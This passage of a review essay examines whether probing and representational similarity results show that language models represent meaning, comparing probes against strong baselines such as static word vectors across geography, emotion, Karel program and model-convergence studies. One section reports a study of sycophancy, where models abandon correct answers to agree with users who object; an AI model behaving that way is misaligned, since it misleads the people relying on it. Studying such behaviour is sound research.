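Immediately after the second failure, the probe was right 82% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 34% after two to four irrelevant turns and to 10% after five to eight, mostly because it answered "locked" instead. Accuracy on accounts that really were locked rose from 59% to as much as 96%. The researchers took this to mean that the model grows more certain that the account is locked. But the probe may have just learned a base rate. Accounts never leave the locked state, so a long stretch without another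 login attempt is probably more common in locked sessions.

A probe's wrong answer could mean that the network has recorded the wrong state, or that it has recorded nothing and the probe is guessing. To distinguish these, the researchers trained two new probes on separate halves of the data and compared their answers where the original probe had been wrong. If the activations held a definite but incorrect state, both probes should find it. They agreed only 34% of the time, and their agreement was at most 62% for any pair of confused states. The original probe had been 79% to 93% confident in these mistakes, so its confidence did not indicate whether the network had recorded anything.

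Agreement between the two probes would not have proved that the network held a false belief, because both could have learned the same shortcut. The low agreement is also hard to reconcile with the drift towards "locked", which should have led the probes to make many of the same mistakes. Linear probes failed to find the count in one small model, which is not enough to establish the researchers' conclusion that the model does not store it at all.

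### Maps of the world from static vectors

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same with the names of 37,539 historical figures to predict year of death. On held-out names, R² was between 0.88 and 0.91 for places and between 0.79 and 0.84 for years, with larger models doing better. Probes with a hidden layer did little better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have learned more than superficial statistics and possess "basic ingredients of a world model".

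Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors in place of activations. This baseline uses no network and only averages the vectors of the words in each name. Depending on the vectors, R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years. The vectors for eastern places were closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", and the vectors for southern places were closer to those for words such as "dengue". A probe can combine thousands of such associations to predict coordinates, even though none of these words specifies a coordinate.

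Two places that share a name have the same average word vector. Barenholtz therefore also used vectors that another algorithm had fitted to individual Wikipedia articles, which gave each place or person its own vector. The results below are for held-out items that have such a vector.

| What the probe uses | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error | R² for year of death | Median error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
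| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places and come close to Llama's on years, but Pythia's typical error on places is less than half that of the article vectors. R² depends heavily on the largest mistakes, so two methods can have the same R² even if one is usually much more precise. When Barenholtz compressed Llama's activations from thousands of dimensions to 300, the same number as in the word averages, Llama's scores fell by only one or two points. The models' advantage over the word averages therefore doesn't come from having more dimensions.

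Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out another explanation for their results. If a model merely records which country a place is in, the probe can learn each country's coordinates from the training data and put every place at the centre of its country, so the coordinates would come from the probe rather than the model. Barenholtz calculated that a predictor that knew only the country would get an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the language models. For years of death, a predictor that knew only the century would get an R² that rounds to 1.00. The overall score is therefore almost useless for judging whether a model can place towns within France.

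Within countries, predictions from Llama correlated only weakly with true positions (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude), and predictions from GloVe hardly correlated at all (0.06 and 0.05). Barenholtz takes this to suggest that the language models do better than GloVe mostly because they sort places into countries and people into centuries more accurately, which richer word associations could allow them to do.

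One of his own analyses suggests that Llama's activations contain more local geography than this. He removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on what was left. Its predictions correlated with positions within countries at 0.55 and 0.53. When he also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. The original probe probably did worse within countries because most of the available R² came from getting the country right. A linear map therefore can't get most of the local ordering in Llama's activations from these static vectors, although better word associations might still supply it.

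Tests that hold out whole regions are harder to pass by memorising coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training their probes. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest Llama-2 model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had no training data from the country. They considered this weak evidence for a map, since the probes often got the direction right but not the distance.

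When Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time, every method did worse than always predicting the average location. R² for latitude and longitude was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama, compared with −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe. The difference from the earlier test makes sense, because a missing continent, unlike a missing country, mostly has no neighbours in the training data. Longitude is a partly unfair test because it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific, so a network that stored positions on a globe would not store longitude linearly. This is a less convincing explanation for the poor latitude results. When Barenholtz left out periods of history instead, the language models did better than the static vectors, with R² of 0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia, compared with −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the article vectors.

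### Pain, emotion, sycophancy and refusal

Barenholtz also reran two 2026 studies of inner states. In one, researchers had found a direction in the activations of 25 language models that separated sentences about pain from controls about fear, sadness and other states. An independent review had tried keyword counts, which reached an AUROC of 0.73, and concluded that vocabulary did not explain the result. In the rerun, averaged static vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. The vectors did much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), which all the language models could do.

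The other study had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with particular emotions without naming the emotion, so that a probe could not depend on the word. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used stories that another model had written under the same instructions. These stories could still contain words that tend to appear with the emotion's name, and static vectors picked the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

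Word counts are an especially strong baseline when the probe operates on text that the model has already written. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. In each conversation, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user objects. The assistant then either gives in or holds its position. The researchers trained probes on activations from the end of that last reply, and trained a TF-IDF classifier on the reply's text.

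| Model and type of sycophancy | Probe (AUROC) | TF-IDF (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, facts | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma, opinions | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama, facts | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The wording of a reply that begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" is enough to reveal its category. Baez and colleagues balanced the average length of the conversations, but this doesn't control for vocabulary. They acknowledge that the Gemma probes may depend partly on surface features. Each test set had only about 100 conversations, so even after averaging over five trials, a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 is too small to show that the activations add anything. The gap of 0.08 for Llama's opinions is more convincing.

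The paper's main conclusion is that Gemma has a shared representation of the two types of sycophancy while Llama has separate ones, because probes trained on one type worked well on the other in Gemma but not in Llama. However, the probes might have transferred in Gemma because it uses the same apologetic phrases in both types of conversation. Training a TF-IDF classifier on one type and testing it on the other would help settle this. The paper also has separate evidence from steering, where a direction from one type changed Gemma's behaviour on the other.

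*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* avoids this problem by taking activations before the model starts to answer. It compares each probe with the strongest of four baselines: TF-IDF on the question, numerical features of the text, those features plus the subject area, and all of these plus a human label for how hard the question should be. The probe for whether the model would refuse or make something up beat the strongest baseline by 16.3 points for a Gemma model but by only 2.2 for a Llama model, which was within the variation between test folds. The probe for whether a Qwen model would answer correctly beat the strongest baseline by only 2.4 points overall and did 2.5 points worse than the baseline on obscure questions.

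Small advantages like these should be discounted further. The paper notes that the probe's score is the highest from 29 layers, while the baseline's is the highest from four classifiers. With more scores to choose from, the probe would tend to score slightly higher even if neither had any real information.

### "Caused the car to stop"

Sometimes the label is itself a surface feature, and then the experiment can't show that the network represents meaning, however strong the baseline. "Larry stopped the car" suggests that he used the brake, whereas "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests a less direct method, such as jumping in front of it. Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice*, tested whether DeBERTa, a network similar to BERT, detects this difference. DeBERTa's answers did not reflect the difference in any of 188 test cases. But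 linear probes distinguished the two kinds of sentence with 100% accuracy at layers 4 to 11, so the network appeared to represent the distinction without using it.

Butnaru and colleagues then replaced "caused" with verbs that have the same grammar but don't suggest indirect causation, as in "The chef wanted the butter to melt". Probes separated these from "The chef melted the butter" with 87.5% to 97.5% accuracy. They concluded that the original probes had mostly detected sentence complexity. At layer 4, the control probe was 87.5% accurate and the original was 100% accurate, so the early layers may contain some information specific to causation.

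Searching for the word "caused" is a much simpler check that would have raised the same doubt. The word appears in every sentence of one kind and none of the other, so the search would also give 100%. The probes' labels marked how each sentence was built, which coincided perfectly with what the sentence implied. A better test would use sentences that have the same construction but differ in how direct the causation is.

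### What it means to match a strong baseline

The pain study shows how much can depend on the choice of baseline. Even the weakest of the 25 language models beat keyword counts by 0.18, but it beat the best static vectors by only 0.03. Reporting only the first comparison gives the network credit for information that a much simpler method can also extract.

There is good reason to use strong baselines, particularly if the claim is that a network goes beyond the statistics of words. That claim covers every method that uses only those statistics, so beating a weak one does little to support it.

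The problem with strong baselines is that they may contain meaning themselves. A researcher can count the words in a sentence without knowing anything else about the language, but nobody could work out the static vector for "Lyon" from the name alone. An algorithm has to learn it from a large body of text, where "Lyon" often appears near words such as "France". The vector is model-free, because it doesn't use the network under test, but it isn't a surface feature of the input. On the view Piantadosi and Hill defend, relations of this kind might even be part of what "Lyon" means.

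The Wikipedia article vectors give the probe more information, because they also identify which Lyon the name refers to. Barenholtz accepts that this makes the comparison unfair to a model that has to infer it from the name. He presents the vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations can support most of the decoding, and doesn't claim that language models lack a model of the world. The human difficulty labels in the refusal study raise a similar issue, since people need some knowledge of the world to judge which facts are obscure.

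In the extreme case, the baseline could be a second language model, which would probably match the first on most probing tasks. Nobody would conclude from this that neither model represented anything. If a network only matches a strong baseline, the probing result can't establish that the network has something the baseline lacks, but the network may still have semantic representations. Beating a strong baseline is better evidence than beating a weak one, provided that both had the same data and the same amount of tuning.

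The right baseline therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is that a network tracks the order of events, the right comparison is the best score possible for methods that ignore order, and static vectors would add nothing to it. If the claim is that a network has built a map from more than word associations, static vectors are the natural baseline, and word counts are too weak. If the claim is only that the network contains some information about where places are, it may not matter that static vectors contain it too.

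Researchers can also change the data instead of looking for stronger baselines. Barenholtz suggests testing items whose described location or date differs from the one their names would usually imply. For example, a story might place a town called Lyon on the coast of Chile. Word associations would still shift the prediction towards France, while a network that represents what the story describes should place the town in South America.

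## Whether tests of relations escape surface similarity

A story that puts Lyon in Chile tests one place at a time. A researcher can also test many items together by checking whether a network's activations for them are related to each other in the same way as their meanings. If a network represents where places are, its activations for Lyon and Geneva should be close together, and its activations for Tokyo should be far from both. These tests use either distances between activations or offsets, which are calculated by subtracting one list of activations from another.

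A matching pattern of relations seems to be better evidence that a network represents meaning than a correctly predicted label. A probe for a yes-or-no property of 108 sentences must get 108 answers right, but the same sentences form 5,778 pairs, and matching thousands of distances by accident is hard. Comparing distances also involves no training, so the result can't come from a probe learning the task. Because the researcher fixes the distance measure beforehand, Newman's objection that some relation will always fit is weaker.

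The main rival explanation is word overlap rather than chance. Texts with similar meanings tend to use similar words, so a network that recorded only word counts would match the pattern of meanings fairly well, and adding more pairs would not show that it was doing only this.

### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008. It can compare spaces that have no units in common, such as a brain scan and a computer model, because it uses only the distances within each. Here are four sentences:

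- A: The dog bit the man.
- B: The man bit the dog.
- C: A hound sank its teeth into him.
- D: The man fed the dog.

The researcher runs them through a network, saves one list of activations for each, and computes the distance between every two lists, often as one minus their cosine. The second set of distances comes from whatever the network is supposed to represent, such as people's ratings of how much two sentences differ in meaning. Four items form 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs. These distances are invented:

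| Pair | Distance in meaning | Rank | Distance in activations | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.62 | 4 |
| A and B | 0.50 | 2 | 0.02 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.55 | 3 | 0.66 | 5 |
| B and D | 0.60 | 4 | 0.11 | 2 |
| A and D | 0.70 | 5 | 0.13 | 3 |
| C and D | 0.80 | 6 | 0.70 | 6 |

Most researchers then correlate the ranks, since the two scales need not be proportional. With m pairs, no ties, and d for the difference between a pair's two ranks, the rank correlation is

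ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − 132/210 = 0.37. The correlation with meaning is positive even though this network has arranged the sentences by shared words. Its representations of A and B are nearly identical, while A is far from C, although A and C mean almost the same thing.

A test of whether a correlation could be due to chance can't treat the pairs of sentences as independent, because each sentence belongs to several pairs. Researchers usually shuffle the sentence labels in one space, leave the distances alone, and recompute ρ. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a ρ at least as high as the true order does. Four sentences have only 24 orders, so p can't be lower than 1/24, but a hundred sentences have more orders than anyone could try. A low p-value is evidence against the hypothesis that the two spaces are unrelated, but with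 enough sentences, a network that recorded only word counts would pass this test too.

### Analogies and the nearest neighbour

The other common relational test uses offsets. If static word vectors encode "verb to -ing form" as a consistent direction, then the step from "debug" to "debugging" should also lead from "scream" to "screaming". For an analogy a : a′ :: b : b′, the method returns the word w that maximises

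cos(w, a′ − a + b)

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, asked how much of the method's success depends on the offset. Applied literally, the method hardly works, because the nearest word to the landing point was b in 93% of problems and a′ in another 5%. Researchers had therefore been excluding the three input words from the possible answers. But once "scream" is excluded, the nearest remaining word may well be "screaming", whatever the offset.

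Linzen tried returning the nearest neighbour of b, without using the example pair. This solved 70% of the problems on singular and plural nouns, and reversing the offset still solved 45%. Across all 14 types of analogy, the full method averaged 60%, 36 percentage points better than the nearest neighbour and 29 points better than a method that ignored only a.

Linzen also reversed each problem, which should make no difference if the offsets are consistent. Accuracy fell by 11 points on average. For cities and US states it fell from 69% to 17%, perhaps because many cities share a state, but it also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals, each of which belongs to one country. Comparison with the baselines also changed which vectors looked best. Of three sets trained with different amounts of context, the one with the lowest accuracy (53%) beat both baselines by the largest margins.

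These figures describe word vectors from a decade ago, not today's language models. The problem, however, follows from the formula. Write o for the offset a′ − a and o′ for b′ − b. If all word vectors have length one, the method ranks the right answer by

(b + o) · b′ = b · b′ + o · b + o · o′

Only the last term compares the two relations. The middle term is the same for every candidate, and the first measures how close the candidate is to the starting word. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) uses a similar decomposition and concludes that the offsets in the standard problems are not similar enough to support the arithmetic. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) cites findings that the method performs worse when the related words are less similar.

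### Taking the surface out of a correlation

RSA needs a baseline for the same reason. A researcher can build a third set of distances from surface features, for example from the weighted word counts of each text, and ask what is left of the correlation between activations and meaning once the surface distances have been accounted for. If A stands for activations, M for meaning and S for surface, the partial correlation is

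r(A,M | S) = (r(A,M) − r(A,S) × r(M,S)) / √((1 − r(A,S)²) × (1 − r(M,S)²))

Suppose the activations correlate with meaning at 0.50 and with surface at 0.60, and meaning correlates with surface at 0.70. If activations and meaning were related only through wording, one would expect a correlation of 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 between them. The formula gives

(0.50 − 0.42) / √(0.64 × 0.51) = 0.08 / 0.57 = 0.14

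Controlling for word counts reduces the correlation from 0.50 to 0.14, and even that remainder may be spurious. Word counts leave out word order, length, punctuation and much else. Suppose that a complete measure of surface similarity would correlate with activations at 0.655 and with meaning at 0.764. The product of these is 0.50, so surface similarity would explain the entire correlation between activations and meaning. Now suppose the researcher has only word counts, which correlate with the complete measure at 0.92 and whose errors are random. The two correlations shrink to 0.60 and 0.70, the figures above, and the formula returns 0.14 even though the network has no information about meaning beyond surface features. Testing more items would make this false remainder look more statistically significant.

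Correction can also remove too much. If the surface distances come from static word vectors, which already contain some meaning, the formula subtracts that meaning along with the wording. The more closely meaning and wording are correlated in the chosen texts, the less any correction can separate them. Choosing texts that are similar in meaning but different in wording, or the reverse, is usually better.

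### Sentences with the same words and different meanings

*When word order matters*, a brain-imaging study in eLife, used 108 sentences in six groups. The sentences in each group share a core vocabulary, but the researchers rearranged the words to change who does what to whom, or added and removed parts of the sentence. Thirty people read the sentences in a scanner, and the researchers compared how far apart the sentences were in the brain responses with how far apart they were in several computer models. One model averaged static word vectors and so ignored word order. Others were transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A "hybrid" model first sorted the words by their role in the event and then gave each role its own vector.

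Over all 5,778 pairs, transformers matched the brain's language areas no better than averaged word vectors did (a difference of 0.001). Most of those pairs have different vocabularies, so a model that knows only the words can tell them apart. The 918 pairs within the groups gave a very different result:

| Model | Mean correlation with brain responses, within groups |
| --- | --- |
| Averaged word vectors | −0.204 |
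| Transformers | −0.045 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 |

The word average does worse than chance because it is almost identical for sentences with swapped roles, while the brain responses to those sentences differ. The first comparison alone could not have distinguished a model of sentence meaning from a list of words.

The study also shows how a surface feature can affect results even after researchers correct for it. The researchers had controlled for the difference in length between the two sentences of a pair, but the brain distances still had a grid-like pattern because any two long sentences produced similar responses. The control couldn't remove this effect because two short sentences also differ little in length. The main results were similar after the researchers also corrected for the length of the shorter sentence.

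Reviewers pointed out that some differences in vocabulary remained within the groups, and that changing the measure of similarity could turn a model's correlation with the brain from positive to negative. One reviewer also argued, and the researchers agreed, that a low correlation doesn't show that transformers lack information about sentence structure. When asked directly to rate how similar the sentences were, GPT-4 came very close to human ratings.

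### Tasks that share neurons

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared tasks instead of sentences. They gave six language models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came in two versions that differed slightly but had different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They used the difference in activations between the versions to estimate how much each neuron (a single unit in the network) contributed to the answer. The 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to each task overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains.

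Tasks about physics mention objects and tasks about people mention feelings, so the wording of the prompts might produce the same groups. Han and colleagues therefore replaced the neuron overlaps with similarities computed from the prompts and ran the same clustering. The adjusted Rand index is 1 if the clusters match the four domains perfectly and about 0 if the match is no better than chance. The last column comes from a regression that predicts neuron overlap from whether two tasks share a domain, controlling for one text measure at a time.

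| Source of the similarities | Adjusted Rand index | Effect of a shared domain after controlling for this measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 | |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| One model's own input vectors | 0.04 | 0.42 |

No text measure recovers the domains nearly as well as the neurons do. However, the effect of a shared domain is much smaller after controlling for sentence embeddings, which come from a network trained to put sentences with similar meanings close together. The effect is still significant, but a better measure might reduce it further. Han and colleagues also computed all four text measures from the original prompts, whereas the neuron scores depend on what changes between the two versions of a prompt, such as a digit in arithmetic. A measure of how similar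 those changes are across tasks would be a closer baseline.

Other evidence partly fills this gap. GPT-2, a much smaller model that failed almost all the reasoning problems, received the same prompts and changes but showed only a weak version of the pattern, mostly due to the language tasks. In the large models, disrupting the top neurons for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. This is evidence that the models use those neurons across related tasks, something similarity scores alone can't show.

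### An artificial language with a known structure

Every measure of meaning in natural language is an approximation. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented languages. In the simplest language, an input consists of an arbitrary number, a colour word and a shape word, such as "768, dark red, small circle", and the network has to output "red circle". There are two colours, four shapes and three variants of each. The network never sees the word "red" alone, and in its training labels, "red circle" is no closer to "red square" than to "blue star".

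Zhao and colleagues measured how similar the network's activations were for pairs of inputs, then correlated these similarities with two reference patterns. The semantic pattern scores each pair 0, 1 or 2 by the number of attributes the inputs share. The label-only pattern scores a pair 1 if the inputs have the same output label and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the activations came to resemble the semantic pattern, with red circles closer to red squares than to blue stars. Later they moved away from it and towards the label-only pattern, especially in larger networks. The result of the test can therefore depend on when in training it is run.

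Comparing two rival patterns is more informative than testing one alone, but these two overlap because inputs with the same label also share both attributes. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis without those pairs and still found the semantic pattern. Shared wording is harder to rule out, because two red inputs use the same colour word about a third of the time. If all variants are equally common, a simple count of shared words would correlate with the semantic pattern at about 0.48. Shared words are present from the start, so they don't easily explain why the resemblance rose during training, but training might amplify their effect. Restricting the test to pairs with no words in common would show whether the pattern depends on shared wording.

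### Whether different models converge

Some researchers compare networks with each other instead of with a measure of meaning. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reported that as vision models and language models get larger, their distances between items become more alike. They suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This agreement could still reflect surface similarity, even though a vision model has never seen the words of a caption. Captions with similar words usually describe similar pictures, so even distances based on the captions' word counts should match a vision model's distances to some extent.

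Their main measure uses 1,024 pictures with captions. For each pair, it finds the picture's 10 nearest neighbours in the vision model and the caption's 10 nearest neighbours in the language model, then calculates the share that the two lists have in common. Two unrelated models would average 10/1,023, or about 1%. Other researchers use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all items at once.

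Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways larger models get higher similarity scores without being more alike. If a model has many activations per item and there are few items, CKA is well above zero even for random numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

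To correct for both, they shuffle which caption goes with which picture, recompute the best match over all layers, and repeat this many times. They take the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed as a threshold τ and turn the real score s into

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. Suppose a small model scores 0.35 with a threshold of 0.15, and a large one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30. The calibrated scores are 0.24 and 0.14, so the order reverses. In the real data, the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

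Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) dispute most of this conclusion in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They argue that among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours aren't very near, so two models can agree just because the set contains no closer match. When they searched among 15 million pictures, the share of neighbours common to a vision model and a language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours when the sets they searched were enlarged in a similar way. With more pictures to choose from, a vision model may find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

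*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared a local measure of which items are near each other with global measures of distance. It adds a global measure that doesn't compare distances. For each model, this measure links all the items into the tree with the shortest total length, then counts the links that two models share. Larger models agreed more on this measure too, even after calibration, but agreement weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match.

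Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that such a tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models, so the tree adds little to the neighbour test. They also attribute the loss of the CKA trend partly to calibrating the best match over all layers. When the layers were fixed at the middle or the end of the models, calibrated CKA still rose with the size of the language model. It is therefore still an open question whether the overall geometry converges.

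Shuffling the captions, like shuffling items in RSA, removes agreement that would arise between unrelated spaces, but not agreement that arises because both spaces follow the same surface features. Gröger and colleagues mention earlier work that regresses input similarity out of such comparisons, which would address this limit.

Even when models do converge, their agreement doesn't show what they have converged on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection to Huh and colleagues, arguing that their hypothesis needs a separate account of what fixes the content of a representation. For example, in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained small networks from scratch on children's stories in English, on several programming languages, or on machine code written in hexadecimal, then gave all of them English sentences to process. Networks trained on machine code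 from different random starting points agreed with each other almost as well as those trained on English (CKA of 0.86 against 0.90). But the machine-code networks' activations varied along only about three directions, and on the main set of sentences they matched human brain responses no better than untrained networks did. The networks trained on English reached a correlation of 0.14 with those responses, about twice the untrained level, although they had no such lead on two other datasets.

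### What a relational result adds to a probe

A probe can pick out one faint direction in the activations and ignore the rest, whereas RSA weights each direction in proportion to how much the activations vary along it. Suppose the distances between activations are the sum of two unrelated parts, and wording accounts for 90% of their variance and meaning for 10%. Their correlation with meaning is then √0.10, or about 0.32, even if a probe could decode the meaning perfectly. A low RSA score is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a semantic property. Unlike a probe's accuracy, a high RSA score on items whose wording and meaning vary independently supports the claim that the property is prominent in the activations and does not come from a trained classifier.

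Relational tests are most useful when the claim is about how several states are arranged. In the experiment on login sessions, the probe treated "no failures", "one failure" and "two failures" as unrelated labels, so it could have scored well even if the network had stored three separate facts and no count. If the network does count, the activations for one failure should lie between those for none and those for two. A researcher could test this with sessions that contain the same events in different orders and therefore have identical word counts. The test would still need a baseline that uses the last few events. Program code allows similar comparisons, with variable names in place of vocabulary.

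## The grid-world experiment that changed what programs mean

Jin and Rinard ran an experiment on program code that would be hard to run in English. They kept the text of every program the same but changed what its commands mean, then compared how well probes could read the old and new meanings from the same activations.

### A robot on a grid

The texts use a small version of Karel, a language that Stanford developed in the 1970s and still uses to teach programming. A robot stands on an 8-by-8 grid, and some of the squares hold obstacles. A program is a list of commands, without loops or conditions. `turnRight` and `turnLeft` turn the robot in place, `move` takes it one square forward unless an obstacle is in the way, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add a marker to its square or remove one.

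Each training text starts with several pairs of grids, written out square by square, and ends with a program. The first grid in a pair shows where the robot starts, and the second shows the result of running the program. No text shows the grid between two commands. Jin and Rinard generated about a million such texts from random programs of 6 to 10 commands. They then trained a transformer with 350 million parameters, starting from random weights, to predict the next token, going through the texts almost six times.

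After training, the network received new pairs of grids and had to write a program for them. Any program that produced the right results counted as correct, and 92.4% of the network's programs did.

At each command, Jin and Rinard saved the network's activations, averaged over its layers, and ran the unfinished program to find the robot's true state. They trained probes to predict the robot's position, the direction it faces, and whether an obstacle is in front of it. Some probes were linear, and others had one or two hidden layers.

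### Accuracy over training

The network learned in three phases. At first it "babbled", writing only a few distinct programs. The probes scored well in this phase, but probably only because they could learn the effects of so few programs by themselves. In the second phase, the network picked up the form of the language and wrote programs that looked plausible but mostly failed. In the third, its programs increasingly worked, and the probes' scores rose with them.

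Over the second half of training, the share of correct programs accounted for 76% to 92% of the variation in the probes' scores, depending on the probe and the state it predicted. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reported p-values correspond to nine checkpoints from one training run, and any two quantities that rise steadily over nine checkpoints will correlate. A linear probe for one set of altered meanings showed no such relation (0.4%), which strengthens the evidence somewhat, but a probe with two hidden layers did (68%).

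Jin and Rinard also tested whether the network had merely memorised grids. The training texts show only the results of six or more commands, so the network had never seen the result of a shorter program. The largest probe still read the robot's direction correctly 87% to 89% of the time after one to five commands. The linear probe's accuracy on direction rose from 51.5% after five commands to 59.9% after six, which suggests that some memorisation also occurred.

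The probes could also predict states that the robot would reach only after commands the network had not yet written. They were compared with a baseline that assumed the robot would stay in its current state. The probes' accuracy fell more slowly with distance than the baseline's, and two states ahead the largest probe was more accurate than the baseline. Jin and Rinard suggest that this amounts to a notion of intent. Part of the result has a simpler explanation, since a network has to compute its next command from its activations, and the text already shows where the robot must end up.

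### The semantic intervention

High probe scores alone don't establish that the network tracks the robot. The activations might hold only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, and the probe could have learned to run the commands itself. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. A control task with random labels can't test it, because random labels don't depend systematically on the commands. A probe would fail on them even with a perfect record of the grids and commands.

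They therefore gave the commands new meanings in two ways.

| Command | Flip | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `turnRight` | Turn left | Move |
| `turnLeft` | Turn right | Turn right |
| `move` | Move | Turn left |
| `pickMarker` | Pick up a marker | Turn right |
| `putMarker` | Put down a marker | Turn left |

The researchers reran each program from the same starting grids under the new meanings to get a new list of states. They then trained a new probe, of the same design as the old one, to predict the new states from the old activations of the network, which had never learned the new meanings.

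Suppose the robot starts out facing north with no obstacles nearby. These are its states after three short programs:

| Program | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `turnRight`, `move` | One square east, facing east | One square west, facing west | One square north, facing west |
| `turnRight`, `turnLeft` | At the start, facing north | At the start, facing north | One square north, facing east |
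| `turnLeft`, `turnRight` | At the start, facing north | At the start, facing north | One square east, facing east |

If the activations hold the starting state and the list of commands, a probe can learn any of the three columns, since each follows from the commands by fixed rules. If they hold only the original state, the last two programs look identical, because both return the robot to where it started. A probe then couldn't recover the fact that the adversarial meanings would send the robot north in one case and east in the other. It could still easily recover the flipped states, because they are mirror images of the original ones.

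A real network may keep both the list and the state. The new probe could then use the list, but the old probe's task would be easier, so it should still score higher. Jin and Rinard therefore treat a significant drop under the new meanings as evidence against the syntactic record hypothesis.

They found a drop in every case. These are the scores for the robot's state after the last command the network had written, with gaps calculated before rounding:

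| Probe | Original | Flip | Gap | Adversarial | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 64.4 | 59.9 | 4.5 | 54.8 | 9.7 |
| One hidden layer | 83.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 | 73.4 | 10.1 |
| Two hidden layers | 85.6 | 83.9 | 1.7 | 82.5 | 3.2 |

Across the previous state, this one and the next three, the gap ranged from 1.4 to 5.9 points for the flip and from 2.3 to 13.4 points for the adversarial meanings. The original meanings had little or no advantage over the flip until the third phase of training, when the network learned to write working programs.

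### Whether the new meanings are as easy to compute

The argument works only if the new states are as easy to compute from a list of commands as the old ones, but the adversarial states are harder. Two of the five commands turn the robot under the original meanings, and four do under the adversarial ones. After one random command, guessing that the robot still faces its starting direction is right 60% of the time under the original meanings, while the best guess under the adversarial ones is right 40% of the time. The chance that two random commands both turn the robot is 16% under the original meanings and 64% under the adversarial ones, and a simple probe will have trouble adding up turns. A network that stored only the list of commands could therefore produce an adversarial gap too.

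As this explanation predicts, the gap was largest for the robot's direction. In a variant of the experiment with linear probes, the adversarial gap after two commands was 25 points for direction, 4 for the robot's position and 1 for obstacles.

The flip doesn't have this problem, since mirror-image states are equally hard to compute. But the text gives the original meanings an advantage, because it shows the grids that result from running the program under them. If the activations hold those result grids, a probe can use them to help infer the robot's original states, especially near the end of the program. It would have to mirror the grids first to get the flipped states.

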